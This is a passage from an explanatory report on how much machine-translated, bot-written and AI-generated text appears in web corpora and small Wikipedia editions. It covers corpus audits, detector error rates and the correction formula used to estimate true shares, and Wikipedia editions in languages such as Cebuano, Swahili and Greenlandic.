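*Quality at a Glance* counts boilerplate as correct in its headline figures. In the Yoruba sample from CCAligned, 35% was counted as correct, and boilerplate made up 18 of those 35 percentage points. An audit of text in Lombard, a language of northern Italy and southern Switzerland with about 3.5 million speakers, shows how much this can matter.

In *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, Signoroni and Rychlý (2026) had a native speaker read 100 random items from each available Lombard corpus, including CulturaX, which combines mC4 with several versions of OSCAR. Every item in the CulturaX sample was in Lombard, so the sample would have scored 100% under the earlier headline measure, but only 7% of the items were useful. The other 93% were boilerplate, nearly all of it from bot-written Wikipedia stubs about towns and railway stations. The reader accepted the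 first use of each template and marked later ones as boilerplate.

In another Lombard collection, a set of 8.7 million Lombard-English pairs, only 1% of the sample was usable. The figure was 12% for HPLT 3.0, a recent web corpus that had mixed in neighbouring languages such as Romansh and Piedmontese. Lombardy is one of the richest regions in Europe, so low-quality corpora are not limited to Africa. They seem to result from having little written text online.

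Copies are harder to notice than templates because a reader sees one item at a time. In *SomaliWeb v1*, Dahir (2026) used software to count them in the Somali part of HPLT v2, which its makers had already cleaned. Of its 966,507 documents, 17.3% were exact copies of others. Of the rest, 10.7% were near-duplicates, sharing at least 80% of their three-word sequences with another page. If each exact copy had its own original, a random sample of 100 documents would include both a copy and its original less than once in 500 attempts. After Dahir merged HPLT with two smaller sources and removed exact copies and very short pages, a language identifier accepted 99.8% of the documents as Somali.

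An audit also cannot reveal text the software threw away. In OSCAR, Kreutzer's readers found only 42 sentences labelled Somali, none of them in Somali, yet Dahir started with nearly a million Somali documents from HPLT alone. A likely reason is OSCAR's language identifier, fastText. When Dahir tested fastText's 176-language model on 200 short texts, it scored 0.14 for Somali on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both false labels and missed ones, while another identifier, langdetect, scored 0.88.

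### Fluent translations that pass

Kreutzer and colleagues acknowledged that they had not estimated how much of each dataset came from machine translation, language models or bots. They also regretted having no label for text that was in the right language but unnatural, so readers who noticed translationese had no way to record it.

An audit of Slovak web text shows what can happen when someone reads a good machine translation. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) gave a language model tools for searching the 26.5 million Slovak documents in FineWeb2, without telling it which faults to expect. The model could read up to 300 documents per run and had to write a rule to pick out each group of bad pages it found. Each run cost between $2.21 and $2.84. A native speaker then labelled a shuffled sample from each group without seeing the web addresses.

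The largest find was a content farm on Google's free web hosting, with 1,408,437 pages stitched together from scraped fragments about finance and other subjects. FineWeb2's filters had let it through because the text looked like Slovak and no page closely resembled another. It made up 5.3% of the documents, 12.3% of the words and 38.7% of one crawl from early 2023. The native speaker judged 14 of 19 sampled pages defective, so readers can catch this kind of farm, and a random sample of 100 pages would include about five of its pages.

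The model found a smaller farm of 73,835 pages, mostly health articles machine-translated from Russian and posted on apparently hijacked websites. These pages were fluent and kept to one subject. The native speaker judged 1 of 14 defective, about the same rate as in a random sample of the corpus (2 of 25). With only 14 labels, the true rate could be as high as 31%, but most of the pages plainly passed.

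The instructions allowed this because they defined good text as "coherent prose a person wrote (or a decent translation)". Midway through the work, the researchers added that a fluent page is still junk if it exists only to carry links or advertising. The reader had given 12 of the 14 labels before that change, so a repeat under the new rule might produce different labels. A smaller audit might miss these pages, since a random sample of 100 documents would include none from the farm about three times in four.

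The model had identified the farm from its web addresses, which began with "slo." on unrelated sites, including one that appeared to belong to an Indian medical college, and contained Russian words in Latin letters. These clues are missing for anyone who reads only the text or audits a corpus that no longer includes the addresses. The model's output suggested that the same operators had published the articles in many other languages. Šuppa and colleagues ran it only on Slovak, so nobody knows whether those languages include Hausa or Swahili.

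## Automatic measurements of machine translation and AI-generated text

A native speaker did not catch the smaller Slovak farm, but its operators had apparently published the same articles in many languages. Software can look for that pattern by comparing billions of sentences. Other software estimates whether a language model wrote a page. Researchers have run both kinds on large parts of Common Crawl. The results seem at first to conflict, because machine translation looks most common in small languages and AI-generated text looks most common in English.

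### How software finds translated sentences

Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, measured multi-way parallelism, the number of languages in which the same sentence appears. They started from ccMatrix, a collection of sentence pairs that researchers at Facebook had extracted from Common Crawl. Schwenk, Wenzek and colleagues (2019), in *CCMatrix*, described how they made an early version in 38 languages:

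1. The software deletes repeated paragraphs, which made up as much as 70% of the raw crawls. It then labels the language of each page and discards pages that score badly with a language model trained on Wikipedia.
2. A neural network called LASER turns each remaining sentence into a list of 1,024 numbers. Sentences that mean the same thing get similar lists, whatever their language.
3. For each pair of languages, the software searches one language's sentences for the closest matches to each sentence in the other. It ignores which website a sentence came from, so a sentence from a Kenyan page can match one from a Finnish page.

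Similarity alone is a poor guide to whether two sentences are translations, because a bland sentence such as "Thank you for your help" is similar to many others. The software therefore divides the similarity of two sentences by the average similarity between each of them and its 16 nearest neighbours in the other language. Schwenk and colleagues used a threshold of 1.06 for pairs with English. If two sentences have a similarity of 0.80 and their average similarity to their neighbours is 0.70, the ratio is 1.14 and the software keeps the pair. If that average is 0.78, the ratio is 1.03 and the software drops the pair.

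Thompson's team used a later version of ccMatrix, with 90 languages and 10.9 billion pairs from 32 crawls, and joined the pairs into groups called tuples. Their program processed the pairs from the highest ratio to the lowest. A pair started a new tuple if neither sentence had come up before, and if one had, the other joined its tuple. An English sentence that matches one Hausa sentence and one Swahili sentence ends up in a tuple of three, so each of the three sentences has a parallelism of three. After removing repeats and near-copies within each language, the program had 6.4 billion sentences in 2.2 billion tuples.

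| Languages in the tuple | Share of tuples | Share of sentences | Translation quality score | Length of English sentences, in characters | English sentences classed as conversation or opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5% | 42.9% | 74.5 | 104 | 22.5% |
| 3–4 | 26.2% | 29.7% | 72.7 | 86 | 29.9% |
| 5–7 | 8.1% | 15.7% | 70.4 | 71 | 33.3% |
| 8 or more | 3.2% | 11.7% | 68.3 | 60 | 40.1% |

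Parallelism is the number of languages in which a translated sentence appears. In ccMatrix, it averaged 4.0 for the ten languages with the most text and 8.6 for the ten with the least.

### Signs of machine translation, and of a motive

A sentence can appear in many languages without any machine translation, as the Jehovah's Witnesses' website shows, so Thompson and colleagues checked translation quality. They used CometQE, a program trained on human ratings that compares a translation with its source, to score a million sentence pairs in each of eight directions between English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese. Translations in tuples of eight or more languages scored 6.2 points lower than those in tuples of two. The gap appeared in all eight directions and at every sentence length, so it wasn't a side effect of the shorter sentences.

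The poor quality of the text suggests machine translation, and few organisations could pay human translators to work in eight or more languages. But the quality test did not include any African language, so the claim that highly parallel Swahili or Hausa is machine-translated depends on those languages following the same pattern as larger ones. This is a reasonable assumption, because the same websites often supply text in both.

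The heavily translated English sentences were also easier for a language model to predict, and they covered different topics. Professional linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences into 20 topics. The share labelled conversation or opinion rose from 22.5% of sentences found in two languages to 40.1% of those found in eight or more, while travel fell from 2.9% to 1.9% and news from 12.2% to 9.5%. If these sentences are typical of what is translated into African languages, much of that text is general advice and little of it reports on any particular place.

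The conversation or opinion category is loose, though. The linguists were instructed to put both a line of fantasy fiction and an angry forum post in it. Short sentences with little context are probably more likely to end up there, and heavily translated sentences are short, so sentence length may explain some of the rise.

Thompson and colleagues searched the web for 100 heavily translated sentences from the conversation category. Most came from articles that took little effort or expertise to write, such as six tips for new boat owners or advice on being taken more seriously at work. The English showed no sign of being a translation. They concluded that someone had probably written the articles in English to earn advertising money, then machine-translated them into many languages to earn more.

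This reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers called their investigation limited. They did not count the adverts on the pages or identify the publishers, and they looked only at English sentences from one topic.

Their paper also suggests that some of this text may come from translation plug-ins, which offer a website in dozens of languages at the click of a button. The makers of ParaCrawl, one of the datasets that Kreutzer's volunteers audited, told them that simple rules for spotting common plug-ins removed most of the matched text in small languages that translation software supports. A content farm might install a plug-in, but so might a hotel or shop that isn't trying to make money from Zulu readers.

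### How much of the web this covers

The 57.1% of sentences that appear in three or more languages is a share of translated sentences only, though it is often misread as the share of the web that is machine-translated. The software had already excluded every sentence for which it found no match, and those made up most of the text in large languages. In English, 9.4% of unique sentences had a match in at least one other language, and in French 17.5% did. If the 57.1% applied to the matched English sentences, about 5% of unique English sentences would appear in three or more languages, and many of those would be originals.

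To calculate what share of a language's sentences had a translation, Thompson and colleagues needed the total number of sentences in that language. Schwenk and colleagues had published totals for only 54 of the 90 languages, so there is no such figure for the 36 smallest. Thompson and colleagues write that a large fraction of the sentences in lower-resource languages had a translation, and that machines therefore produced a large fraction of all web text in those languages, but they had totals for only the larger of those languages.

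The ten languages with an average parallelism of 8.6 are all among the 36. If one of them has ten million sentences online and nine million have a match, the average applies to almost everything online in that language. If only one million have a match, it applies to a tenth of the sentences, and the rest may well be local writing. The study cannot distinguish these cases.

Several features of the method could push the results in either direction:

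- LASER favours machine translation. On professional test material, it rated machine translations about 2.8% closer to the source than human ones, so ccMatrix probably contains too many of them.
- Common Crawl finds pages by following links, and many pages link to their own translations, which may make translated pages too common in the archive.
- LASER misses more matches in small languages, which would make translated text there look rarer than it is.
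- Language identification makes mistakes. The early version of ccMatrix used fastText, the identifier that did so badly on Somali in Dahir's test.

The crawls ran from December 2017 to February 2020, before ChatGPT and before Meta's 2022 release of NLLB-200, a free model that translates about 200 languages. Machine translation covered fewer African languages during the crawls than it does now. The researchers warn that their findings do not extend to languages that translation software did not support, because nobody could have mass-produced machine translations in them. Web text in some of those languages may have changed a great deal since, but nobody seems to have repeated the measurement on newer crawls.

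They also suggested that a developer could use the method to remove sentences that appear in many languages from a small language's corpus. This would remove much of the machine translation without judging the text itself, but it would also remove human translations of scripture. They worried that models trained on translated text become less fluent and invent more facts, but they did not train a model to test this.

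### From flagged pages to a true share

Parallelism does not reveal a page that a language model or bot wrote in only one language, so researchers use AI detectors for such pages. Some detectors are classifiers trained on examples of human and machine writing. Others measure how predictable a text is to a language model, because machine text tends to be more predictable.

Detectors miss some AI-written pages and flag some human-written ones. A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI-written pages that it flags, and its specificity is the share of human-written pages that it does not flag. If both are known, the true share of AI-written pages can be calculated from the share of all pages that the detector flags.

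Call the true share p. The flagged pages consist of the AI-written pages that the detector catches and the human-written pages that it flags by mistake:

observed = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Multiplying out the brackets and collecting the terms that contain p gives:

observed + specificity − 1 = p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Dividing both sides by the last bracket gives the correction, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen correction:

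p = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector flags 10% of pages and has a specificity of 0.98. If its sensitivity is 0.90, the true share is 0.08 / 0.88, or about 9%. If its sensitivity is 0.50, the true share is 0.08 / 0.48, or about 17%. The table gives the true share for the same 10% under other error rates.

| Sensitivity | Specificity 0.98 | Specificity 0.95 | Specificity 0.90 |
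|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9% | 6% | 0% |
| 0.70 | 12% | 8% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 17% | 11% | 0% |
| 0.36 | 24% | 16% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 62% | 50% | 0% |

In the last column, false positives on human pages account for every flag, so the flags are no evidence of AI text. By contrast, a detector that misses most AI pages but rarely flags human ones can flag one page in ten when machines wrote most of them. A detector whose sensitivity and specificity add up to 1 is no better than guessing, and the formula divides by zero.

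The correction applies to a share measured across many pages and cannot show who wrote any one of them. If machines wrote 5% of a set of stories, a detector with a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.98 would flag 4.4% of them, and people would have written about four in ten of the flagged stories. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denied using AI.

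### AI-generated text in Common Crawl

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) applied a more elaborate version of this correction to 5,118,347 pages from 71 Common Crawl releases from January 2019 to August 2026. Among pages with at least 500 characters of running text, they counted those whose text a language model had written or edited.

They drew up to 20,000 web domains from each release, then picked pages at random within each domain. A plain random sample would have contained few pages from the best-known sites, so they first sorted the domains into six tiers by PageRank, a score that is high when many well-linked sites link to a domain. They sampled from every tier and then weighted the results to match the whole release.

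Two detectors scored the pages. An open version of Pangram, a trained classifier, scored all of them. Binoculars, which measures how predictable the text is, scored only pages that contained English.

Visokay and colleagues measured how often Pangram wrongly flags human writing by running it on the 30 releases from before 2022, when language models had written very little of the web. It flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the pages with English and another language. To check that these were mistakes and not early AI text, they ran Pangram 4, a stronger commercial version, on 20,100 of the old pages, and it flagged two. They measured sensitivity on collections of text with known authorship. On one, the open Pangram caught 72% of the English texts that a model had written in full.

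For each kind of page, the statistical model jointly estimates the error rates and the true share of pages with AI-written or AI-edited text. Its overall estimate of that share for August 2026 is 23.6%, with a margin of less than one percentage point. The share had grown by 4.6 points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. In August 2026 it was 32.8% for English-only pages, 20.2% for pages that mix English with another language, and 17.0% for pages with no English.

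AI text was least common on the most linked sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, at 11.6%, and reached 27.5% on the least linked. The two lowest tiers, which hold small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, accounted for 79% of the growth since December 2021. But they also held about 70% of the pages, so growth there was only somewhat faster than elsewhere, at 24 percentage points against 16 in the other tiers together.

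A content farm's page on a town in northern Ghana would probably be in one of the lowest tiers, and so would the website of the town's farmers' association. A developer who tried to avoid AI text by dropping sites that few others link to would also lose many first-hand accounts of under-documented places.

The study gives no figure for Africa in any language. It sorts web addresses into .com, .org, .net, .edu, .gov and a single class for everything else, so Kenyan and Nigerian domains are grouped with German ones. The 32.8% figure covers English pages about Africa along with other English pages, and the share for Africa alone could be higher or lower.

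These figures, like the count of AI-written articles in American newspapers, do not measure the share of spun text, because they include original reporting that a model polished and leave out copies made by synonym substitution.

### One estimate for every language but English

The 17.0% for pages without English is the least reliable estimate in the study. It combines French, Japanese, Russian, Swahili and all other languages. Binoculars didn't score these pages because it caught only 15% of AI text in languages other than English. The estimate therefore depends on the open Pangram detector alone.

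That detector's sensitivity outside English was 0.363. Visokay and colleagues measured it on 2,782 texts that models current in 2023 had written in Arabic, Bulgarian, Chinese, German, Indonesian, Italian, Russian and Urdu. The set included no language from sub-Saharan Africa. Of the non-English pages in the sample, 55.5% were in languages for which the team had no test texts of any kind.

Pangram 4 caught 70.8% of the same texts, so detection was possible. Another open detector, which the team tried and dropped, caught 0.5%. How much AI text a researcher finds outside English therefore depends heavily on the detector.

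The model also allowed each detector's accuracy to change once, after 2021, because newer AI text might be easier or harder to detect. For non-English pages, it raised the open Pangram's sensitivity from 0.36 to about 0.55. If the sensitivity had stayed at 0.36, the correction formula would give an AI share of roughly 26% instead of 17% for the same number of flags. When Visokay and colleagues allowed no change in accuracy, the estimate for the whole web rose from 23.6% to 27.7%, but the model fitted the data much worse.

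Across 15 fitted versions that allowed both the change in accuracy and a trend over time, the estimate for pages without English ranged from 13.3% to 18.4%. The estimate for English was well above that for the other languages in every version, so AI text is very probably more common in English than in the other languages taken together, though the size of the gap is less certain.

No similar range exists for Hausa. If the open Pangram flagged 10% of Hausa pages, the true share of AI-generated pages could be 9% if the detector works well in Hausa, or 62% if it works about as badly as Binoculars does outside English. Both figures assume a specificity of 0.98, which nobody seems to have measured on Hausa web pages either.

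Specificity would be easier to measure than sensitivity, since a researcher can run the detector on Hausa pages from before 2022 and count how many it flags. Measuring sensitivity requires Hausa text known to be machine-written, from several models and on several subjects. Such text is easy to produce, but it must resemble what people put on the web.

### Detectors tested on African languages

For *Who Wrote This?* (2025), Sani, Soy and colleagues collected 2,586 articles from the websites of seven Hausa news outlets and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash write an article of similar length from each headline. They then trained four language models built for African languages to tell the collected articles from the generated ones. The best, AfroXLMR, did so with 99.23% accuracy.

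With error rates that low, a count of flagged pages would need almost no correction. But the test covered only news, and all the machine text came from a single model. A farm that uses a different model, or writes health advice instead of news, might go unnoticed. Spun text is also mostly rephrased human writing, which is harder to detect than text generated from scratch. Sani and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with English reviews, in which a detector correctly classified 98% of texts when ChatGPT had written the machine ones from scratch, but only 79% when ChatGPT had rephrased human ones.

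Detectors that measure predictability have a more basic problem outside English. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) compared several detectors on text in 18 languages and reports that Binoculars and the similar Fast-DetectGPT largely failed, especially on non-Latin scripts and languages with many accent marks. Their language models split such text into very small pieces, which makes predictability estimates unstable. The detectors probably have the same problem with Amharic, which uses a non-Latin script, and Yoruba, which marks tones with accents.

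Detecting machine translation is a different task from detecting AI-written text. In *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) tested whether software can recognise machine translation in Swahili, Afrikaans, English and Spanish. They collected sentences translated by people, had four open models translate the same originals, and gave detectors only the translations. They asked three leading AI models of 2025 to label each text as human or machine translation without special training. They also trained two smaller classifiers, mDeBERTa and XLM-R, on 3,000 examples for each of the two African languages.

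The table shows sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 for Swahili. The correction formula divides by this number, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for guessing.

| Detector | Formal sentences (FLORES+) | Conversational sentences (SMOL) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5 | −0.11 | 0.18 |
| mDeBERTa, single sentences | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| mDeBERTa, longer passages | 0.46 | 0.24 |
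| XLM-R, single sentences | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| XLM-R, longer passages | 0.50 | 0.68 |

On formal Swahili, the three AI models did about as well as guessing, or worse. They classified most texts as human-written, including most of the machine translations. GPT-5 identified only 14% of the machine translations. Newer models, which the study did not test, might do better.

The trained classifiers did better, particularly on passages of up to 300 tokens (usually two to five sentences). A machine translation can get every sentence right and still join them awkwardly. But the results vary in ways that are hard to predict. XLM-R had its best Swahili score on conversational text, although it was trained only on formal text. Afrikaans was easier, and mDeBERTa scored 0.94 on formal passages. A low score also magnifies errors. Dividing by 0.24 turns an error of one percentage point in the share of flagged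 text into an error of about four points in the estimate.

Two features of the experiment suggest that detectors would do worse on real web pages. First, Yemanberhan and colleagues tested the Swahili and Afrikaans classifiers only on output from the four translation models that had supplied the training examples. In English and Spanish, they also tested output from three commercial systems not used in training, and both classifiers caught less of it in every test. In a typical case, the share of machine-translated English medical text that mDeBERTa caught fell from 84% to 75%. Second, detection depended on translation quality. Claude, given a few examples first, caught 46% of poor machine translations but only 17% of good ones. As translation into Swahili improves, such detectors will miss more machine-translated text.

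The experiment also compared machine translation only with human translation. A Swahili corpus should also contain plenty of text originally written in Swahili, such as reports by a journalist in Mombasa. Classifiers might identify such text as human more easily, or might misclassify it because it differs from their training data.

### Why the results only seem to clash

Thompson and colleagues found the most machine-made text in small languages, while Visokay and colleagues found more of it in English than elsewhere. The results differ partly because the first study's crawls ended in February 2020 and the second study's estimates cover the years since ChatGPT's release.

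The two studies' definitions explain more of the difference between their estimates. Visokay and colleagues treated pages from before 2022 as human-written when they measured their detectors' mistakes. Those pages include crawls from 2019 and early 2020 that Thompson's team also used, so a Swahili page that Google Translate produced in 2019 counts as machine translation in Thompson's study and as human writing in Visokay's. Nobody tested the detectors on machine translation, so it is unclear how they treat it in later years. A page that ChatGPT translated into Swahili in 2026 fits the definition of AI-generated text, but the detector may not flag it. Machine translation and AI-generated text overlap by an unknown amount, so the two estimates cannot be added together.

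The studies also measure different things. One measures the share of translated sentences that appear in several languages, while the other measures the share of pages with AI text among all pages with enough text to test.

Other estimates from 2026 differ for similar reasons, as Visokay and colleagues explain. *The impact of AI-generated text on the internet*, by Dolezal and colleagues, found that AI had written or helped to write about 35% of new English pages in the Internet Archive by mid-2025. New pages contain more AI text than the web as a whole, which still includes pages published before 2022. The Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI?* reported a share of 10% for English pages in Common Crawl, without correcting for the detector's mistakes. Pew also kept pages with hardly any text. Visokay and colleagues calculate that their own detector would flag 13%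 to 19% of English pages if they had done the same, which is much closer to Pew's figure but still higher.

We can learn little about African languages from these estimates because they make up so little of the text measured. If they account for less than 0.5% of the non-English pages in Common Crawl, as they do in FineWeb2, the 17.0% figure would change by less than half a percentage point whether machines wrote all of the African-language pages or none.

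## Bots and machine translation in small Wikipedia editions

Estimates of machine-made text on the open web depend on detectors, and researchers have tested few of these detectors on African languages. On Wikipedia, by contrast, a researcher can often look up how a page began. The software keeps past versions of each article and records which account made each change. It also tags changes that editors make with certain tools, including ContentTranslation, Wikipedia's own translation tool.

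### Why Wikipedia matters so much for small languages

Wikipedia has more than 340 active language editions with about 65 million articles, and its licence lets anyone copy the text. English Wikipedia is a tiny part of the English text a model developer can collect. In a language with few newspapers online, Wikipedia can be one of the largest collections of ordinary prose, since much of the remaining text is religious. Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) note in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* that Wikipedia supplied training text for the early multilingual models mBERT and XLM, and the raw material for many of the tests researchers use to compare models.

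Wikipedia also influences which pages developers keep from other websites. CCNet, a set of programs for sorting Common Crawl by language, uses a classifier trained on Wikipedia, and some quality filters favour web pages that resemble Wikipedia articles. A fault in a small edition can therefore affect the rest of a language's corpus. Tatariya and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Alabi and others, who found that the Yorùbá and Twi editions lacked necessary accent marks and seemed to be the work of non-native speakers. A filter that used the Yorùbá edition as its standard could favour web pages that also lack these marks.

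### From a database row to an article

A Wikipedia bot is a program that edits through its own account. Many bots do chores such as repairing links, but some write articles. The most productive of these is Lsjbot, which Sverker Johansson developed for the Swedish edition and also ran on the editions in Cebuano and Waray, two languages of the Philippines. It had created 2.7 million articles by 2014, mostly about living things and geographical features. Lsjbot does not use a language model. For a village or a hill, it works roughly like this:

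1. The program reads a row from a gazetteer such as GeoNames, a free database that lists a place's name, type, country and coordinates.
2. It chooses a template for that type of place in the target language and fills in the blanks.
3. It looks up the coordinates in other datasets and adds details such as elevation and climate.
4. It publishes the page and moves to the next row.

The program can produce a Cebuano article about a hill in Burkina Faso as easily as one about a hill in Sweden. The resulting text about Africa, written in a Philippine language, contains only information that was already in the databases.

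Tatariya and colleagues print three short articles in Pangasinan, another Philippine language, that all follow one template. In English it would be roughly:

{Name} is a region of the Philippines. In the census of 1 July 2024 it had {population} people and {homes} homes. Its area is {area} sq. km.

An editor can fill in such a template by hand, and a bot can do it thousands of times. These are the values in the three articles, with a last row that divides people by homes:

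| Field | Central Visayas | Ilocos Region | Central Luzon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 6,640,875 | 5,342,453 | 12,989,074 |
| Homes | 1,966,588 | 1,306,256 | 2,511,783 |
| Area (sq. km) | 15,895.66 | 13,012.60 | 22,014.63 |
| People per home | 3.4 | 4.1 | 5.2 |

Households in Central Luzon are unlikely to be 50% larger than those in Central Visayas. More likely, someone updated the populations to 2024 but kept the home counts from earlier censuses. The area of Central Visayas also looks out of date. The Philippines moved two provinces out of the region in June 2024, and the area in the article seems to include them, while the population does not. Each number was probably right at some point, but they were never all right at the same time.

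A bot also copies the errors in its gazetteer. If the database lists a village in Mali under both a French spelling and a local one, the bot may write two articles about it. If someone rounded the coordinates to the nearest minute of arc, the point can be more than 900 metres too far north or south, and the bot may then report the wrong elevation. It may also describe a settlement as inhabited decades after people abandoned it.

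Some template pages contain even less. In the edition in Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana, Tatariya and colleagues found 48 place pages with exactly the same sentence, which means roughly that "this town" is in Zabzugu Municipal Assembly, in Ghana's Northern Region. The names of the towns, such as Sawieb and Tayondo, appear only as page titles. If a developer's software drops the titles, a model is trained on the same sentence 48 times without any of the towns' names.

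### How much bots wrote, and what a filter removes

In 2023, Alshahrani and colleagues used account registrations and other records to estimate how much of each Wikipedia edition bots had written. Tatariya and colleagues repeat their figures of 99% for Cebuano, 90% for Waray and 68% for Swedish. Swedish has plenty of other text online, so bot-written text affects its corpora less.

Few people are available to check the bots' work. In November 2026 the Cebuano edition had 6,116,266 articles and 245 active users, or about 25,000 articles per user. The Zulu edition had 12,732 articles and 120 active users, or about 106 articles per user.

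Tatariya's team then treated every edition except English as if it were raw web text and ran it through three cleaning steps:

| Step | What it removes | Share of articles | Share of characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script filter | Characters from outside the language's writing systems | 0.01% | 3.33% |
| Exact matching | Articles with the same text as another | 1% | 0.16% |
| Near-duplicate removal | Articles that score above 0.85 out of 1 for overlap with another | 28.33% | 8.18% |
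| All three | | 29.36% | 11.68% |

The near-duplicates made up 28% of the articles but 8% of the characters, so on average they were about a quarter as long as the remaining articles. Editions that lost the most to this step also tended to have the highest bot shares (correlation 0.63). The Cebuano edition lost 80% of its articles, the Vietnamese 58%, the Swedish 47% and the Dutch 35%.

The cleaning step removes repetition regardless of who wrote it, and it leaves many bot articles in place. It kept 20% of the articles in the Cebuano edition. If bots wrote 99% of that edition, people wrote at most 1%, so at least 19 of every 20 remaining articles came from bots.

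The Yorùbá edition had a different problem, duplicate articles. Exact matching removed almost 60% of its 33,819 articles, and many of the removed articles contained only the word *Ìtokasí* ("Reference"). The original count was more than twice the number of articles left, so it overstated the supply of Yorùbá text.

Small editions are not always poor. Tatariya and colleagues sorted Wikipedia editions into four groups by how much text survived filtering, and 113 editions in the least-resourced languages fell into the best group. Yorùbá and Twi fell into the bottom two groups, along with Swedish and Cebuano. But a place in the best group shows only that an edition's articles differ from one another and use the right script, so bad machine translations on different topics would also pass.

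### What happened when models trained on the cleaned text

Tatariya and colleagues published the final version of the study in July 2026. It compares models trained on the full editions with models trained on the cleaned ones. The table gives the change in test score after cleaning, in points out of 100.

| Model | Test | Effect of cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Small new models, one for each of 50 languages | Sorting sentences by topic | Mostly within 5 points either way; Cebuano gained 12, Acehnese lost 12 |
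| XLM-R, an existing multilingual model, adapted to languages it had not covered | Sorting sentences by topic | Little change in the best group of editions; gains in most others, including 8 for Acehnese |
| The same adapted models | Reading comprehension | Gains in every language but one |
| New multilingual model, trained on the 100 largest editions | Reading comprehension | Mostly within 5 points |
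| The same multilingual model | Judging whether one sentence follows from another | Losses of up to 3 points in all but two languages |

Some models might have performed adequately after training on the cleaned text only because they didn't need as much text. To check this, the researchers also trained the small models on randomly chosen articles, matching the number in each cleaned set. These models generally did worse than those trained on the cleaned text, especially in the editions that had lost the most articles. The removed articles were therefore less useful for training than average articles.

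Removing poor text can do harm when an edition is small. The Wikipedia edition in Acehnese, a language of Indonesia, had only about 13,000 articles, and filtering removed 54% of them. A model trained from scratch did worse on the remaining text, but XLM-R, which had already been trained on a large amount of text in other languages, did better.

None of these tests includes questions about places, so the results do not show whether a model learns any geography from millions of gazetteer articles. The models were also an older kind that classifies text rather than generating it. The researchers tried similar training on DeepSeek, which generates text, but its error was so low from the start that it had evidently already trained on Wikipedia.

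### Counting translated articles in Swahili

Machine translation leaves fewer repeated sentences than a template, so a researcher has to look at the edit history. Chen (2026) did this in *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion*, a comparison of how 20 editions describe the same 150 concepts, such as democracy, DNA and pilgrimage. Chen wanted to know whether bots and translation tools had made the editions look more alike than their editors would have, and audited 889 of the articles. An article counted as bot- or translation-made if it met any of three conditions:

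- Someone created it with ContentTranslation, according to the tag in its history.
- An account whose name ends in "bot" created it.
- More than half of the accounts behind its last 30 changes had names ending in "bot".

By this count, 44 of the 106 Swahili articles (41.5%) were made by bots or translation, compared with 13.3% of all 889 articles. The share was 15% in Hindi, 13% in Vietnamese, and 7% or below in most European editions. Without Swahili, the overall share falls to about 9.5%. Chen checked every available article in Swahili, Hindi, Thai, Vietnamese and Indonesian, but only 15 concepts in each of the other 15 editions. Those five languages account for three-quarters of the articles, so the overall share isn't an average for Wikipedia.

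The username test would catch Lsjbot, but it would also catch a person who edits as "Talbot" and miss a bot with an ordinary name. The third condition can also flag an article that a person wrote and maintenance bots later tidied. The tag does not identify text pasted from Google Translate or translations made before ContentTranslation existed. Chen's concepts are general, so the 41.5% may not hold for Swahili articles about towns or politicians.

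Volunteers on four African-language editions told Jacob Judah of MIT Technology Review in September 2025 that they estimated 40% to 60% of articles were uncorrected machine translations. They may overestimate the share because they often repair bad articles, but they can also recognise pasted translations that no tag records. The Swahili figure is at the low end of their range, but the two do not confirm each other, because Chen's count includes translations that an editor may have corrected.

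### The closure of the Greenlandic edition

Greenlandic is the official language of Greenland and has roughly 60,000 speakers. On 12 September 2025 the Wikimedia Language Committee, which oversees the opening and closing of editions, accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia. According to the committee's statement, *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, and most articles were short or unintelligible. Some of the nonsense came from experimental Greenlandic translation programs, and later from tools such as Google Translate.

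One active administrator, who had academic training in the language, had been finding and deleting these articles. The committee decided that nobody would protect the edition in the long run, and that the edition risked harming the language. It also noted that attitudes to the project in Greenland seemed negative.

The Greenlandic Wikipedia may lack editors partly for reasons outside Wikipedia. *Greenland*, by the Italian research institute Eurac Research, treats the edition as one case of a wider marginalisation of Greenlandic. Many Greenlanders study in Denmark, where academic life is in Danish and English, and public authorities often produce legal documents in Danish. Many of the people best placed to write an encyclopedia in Greenlandic therefore do their professional writing in another language.

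The committee sent the remaining articles to the Incubator, the site where new editions develop before approval.

### The case for translation tools

Defenders of translation tools usually argue that a small community cannot write an encyclopedia from scratch. A translator can produce a Swahili article on DNA in an afternoon, while writing an original one might take a week and require sources the writer cannot get. ContentTranslation also shows the original beside the draft, and it can block publication if the editor leaves too much of the machine translation unchanged.

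Chen's numbers give this argument some support. The Swahili edition had usable articles on 106 of the 150 concepts, or 71%, the lowest share of the 20 editions. Without the 44 that Chen flagged, it would have had 62, or 41%. Some of the 44 might exist anyway, because the count includes articles that bots had only maintained, but readers would probably have lost many of them.

Translated articles are less useful to a model developer than to a reader. A model can learn scientific Swahili from a good translation of an English article on DNA, but the article contains no first-hand account of Tanzania or Kenya. If the translation is poor, the model learns bad Swahili from it.

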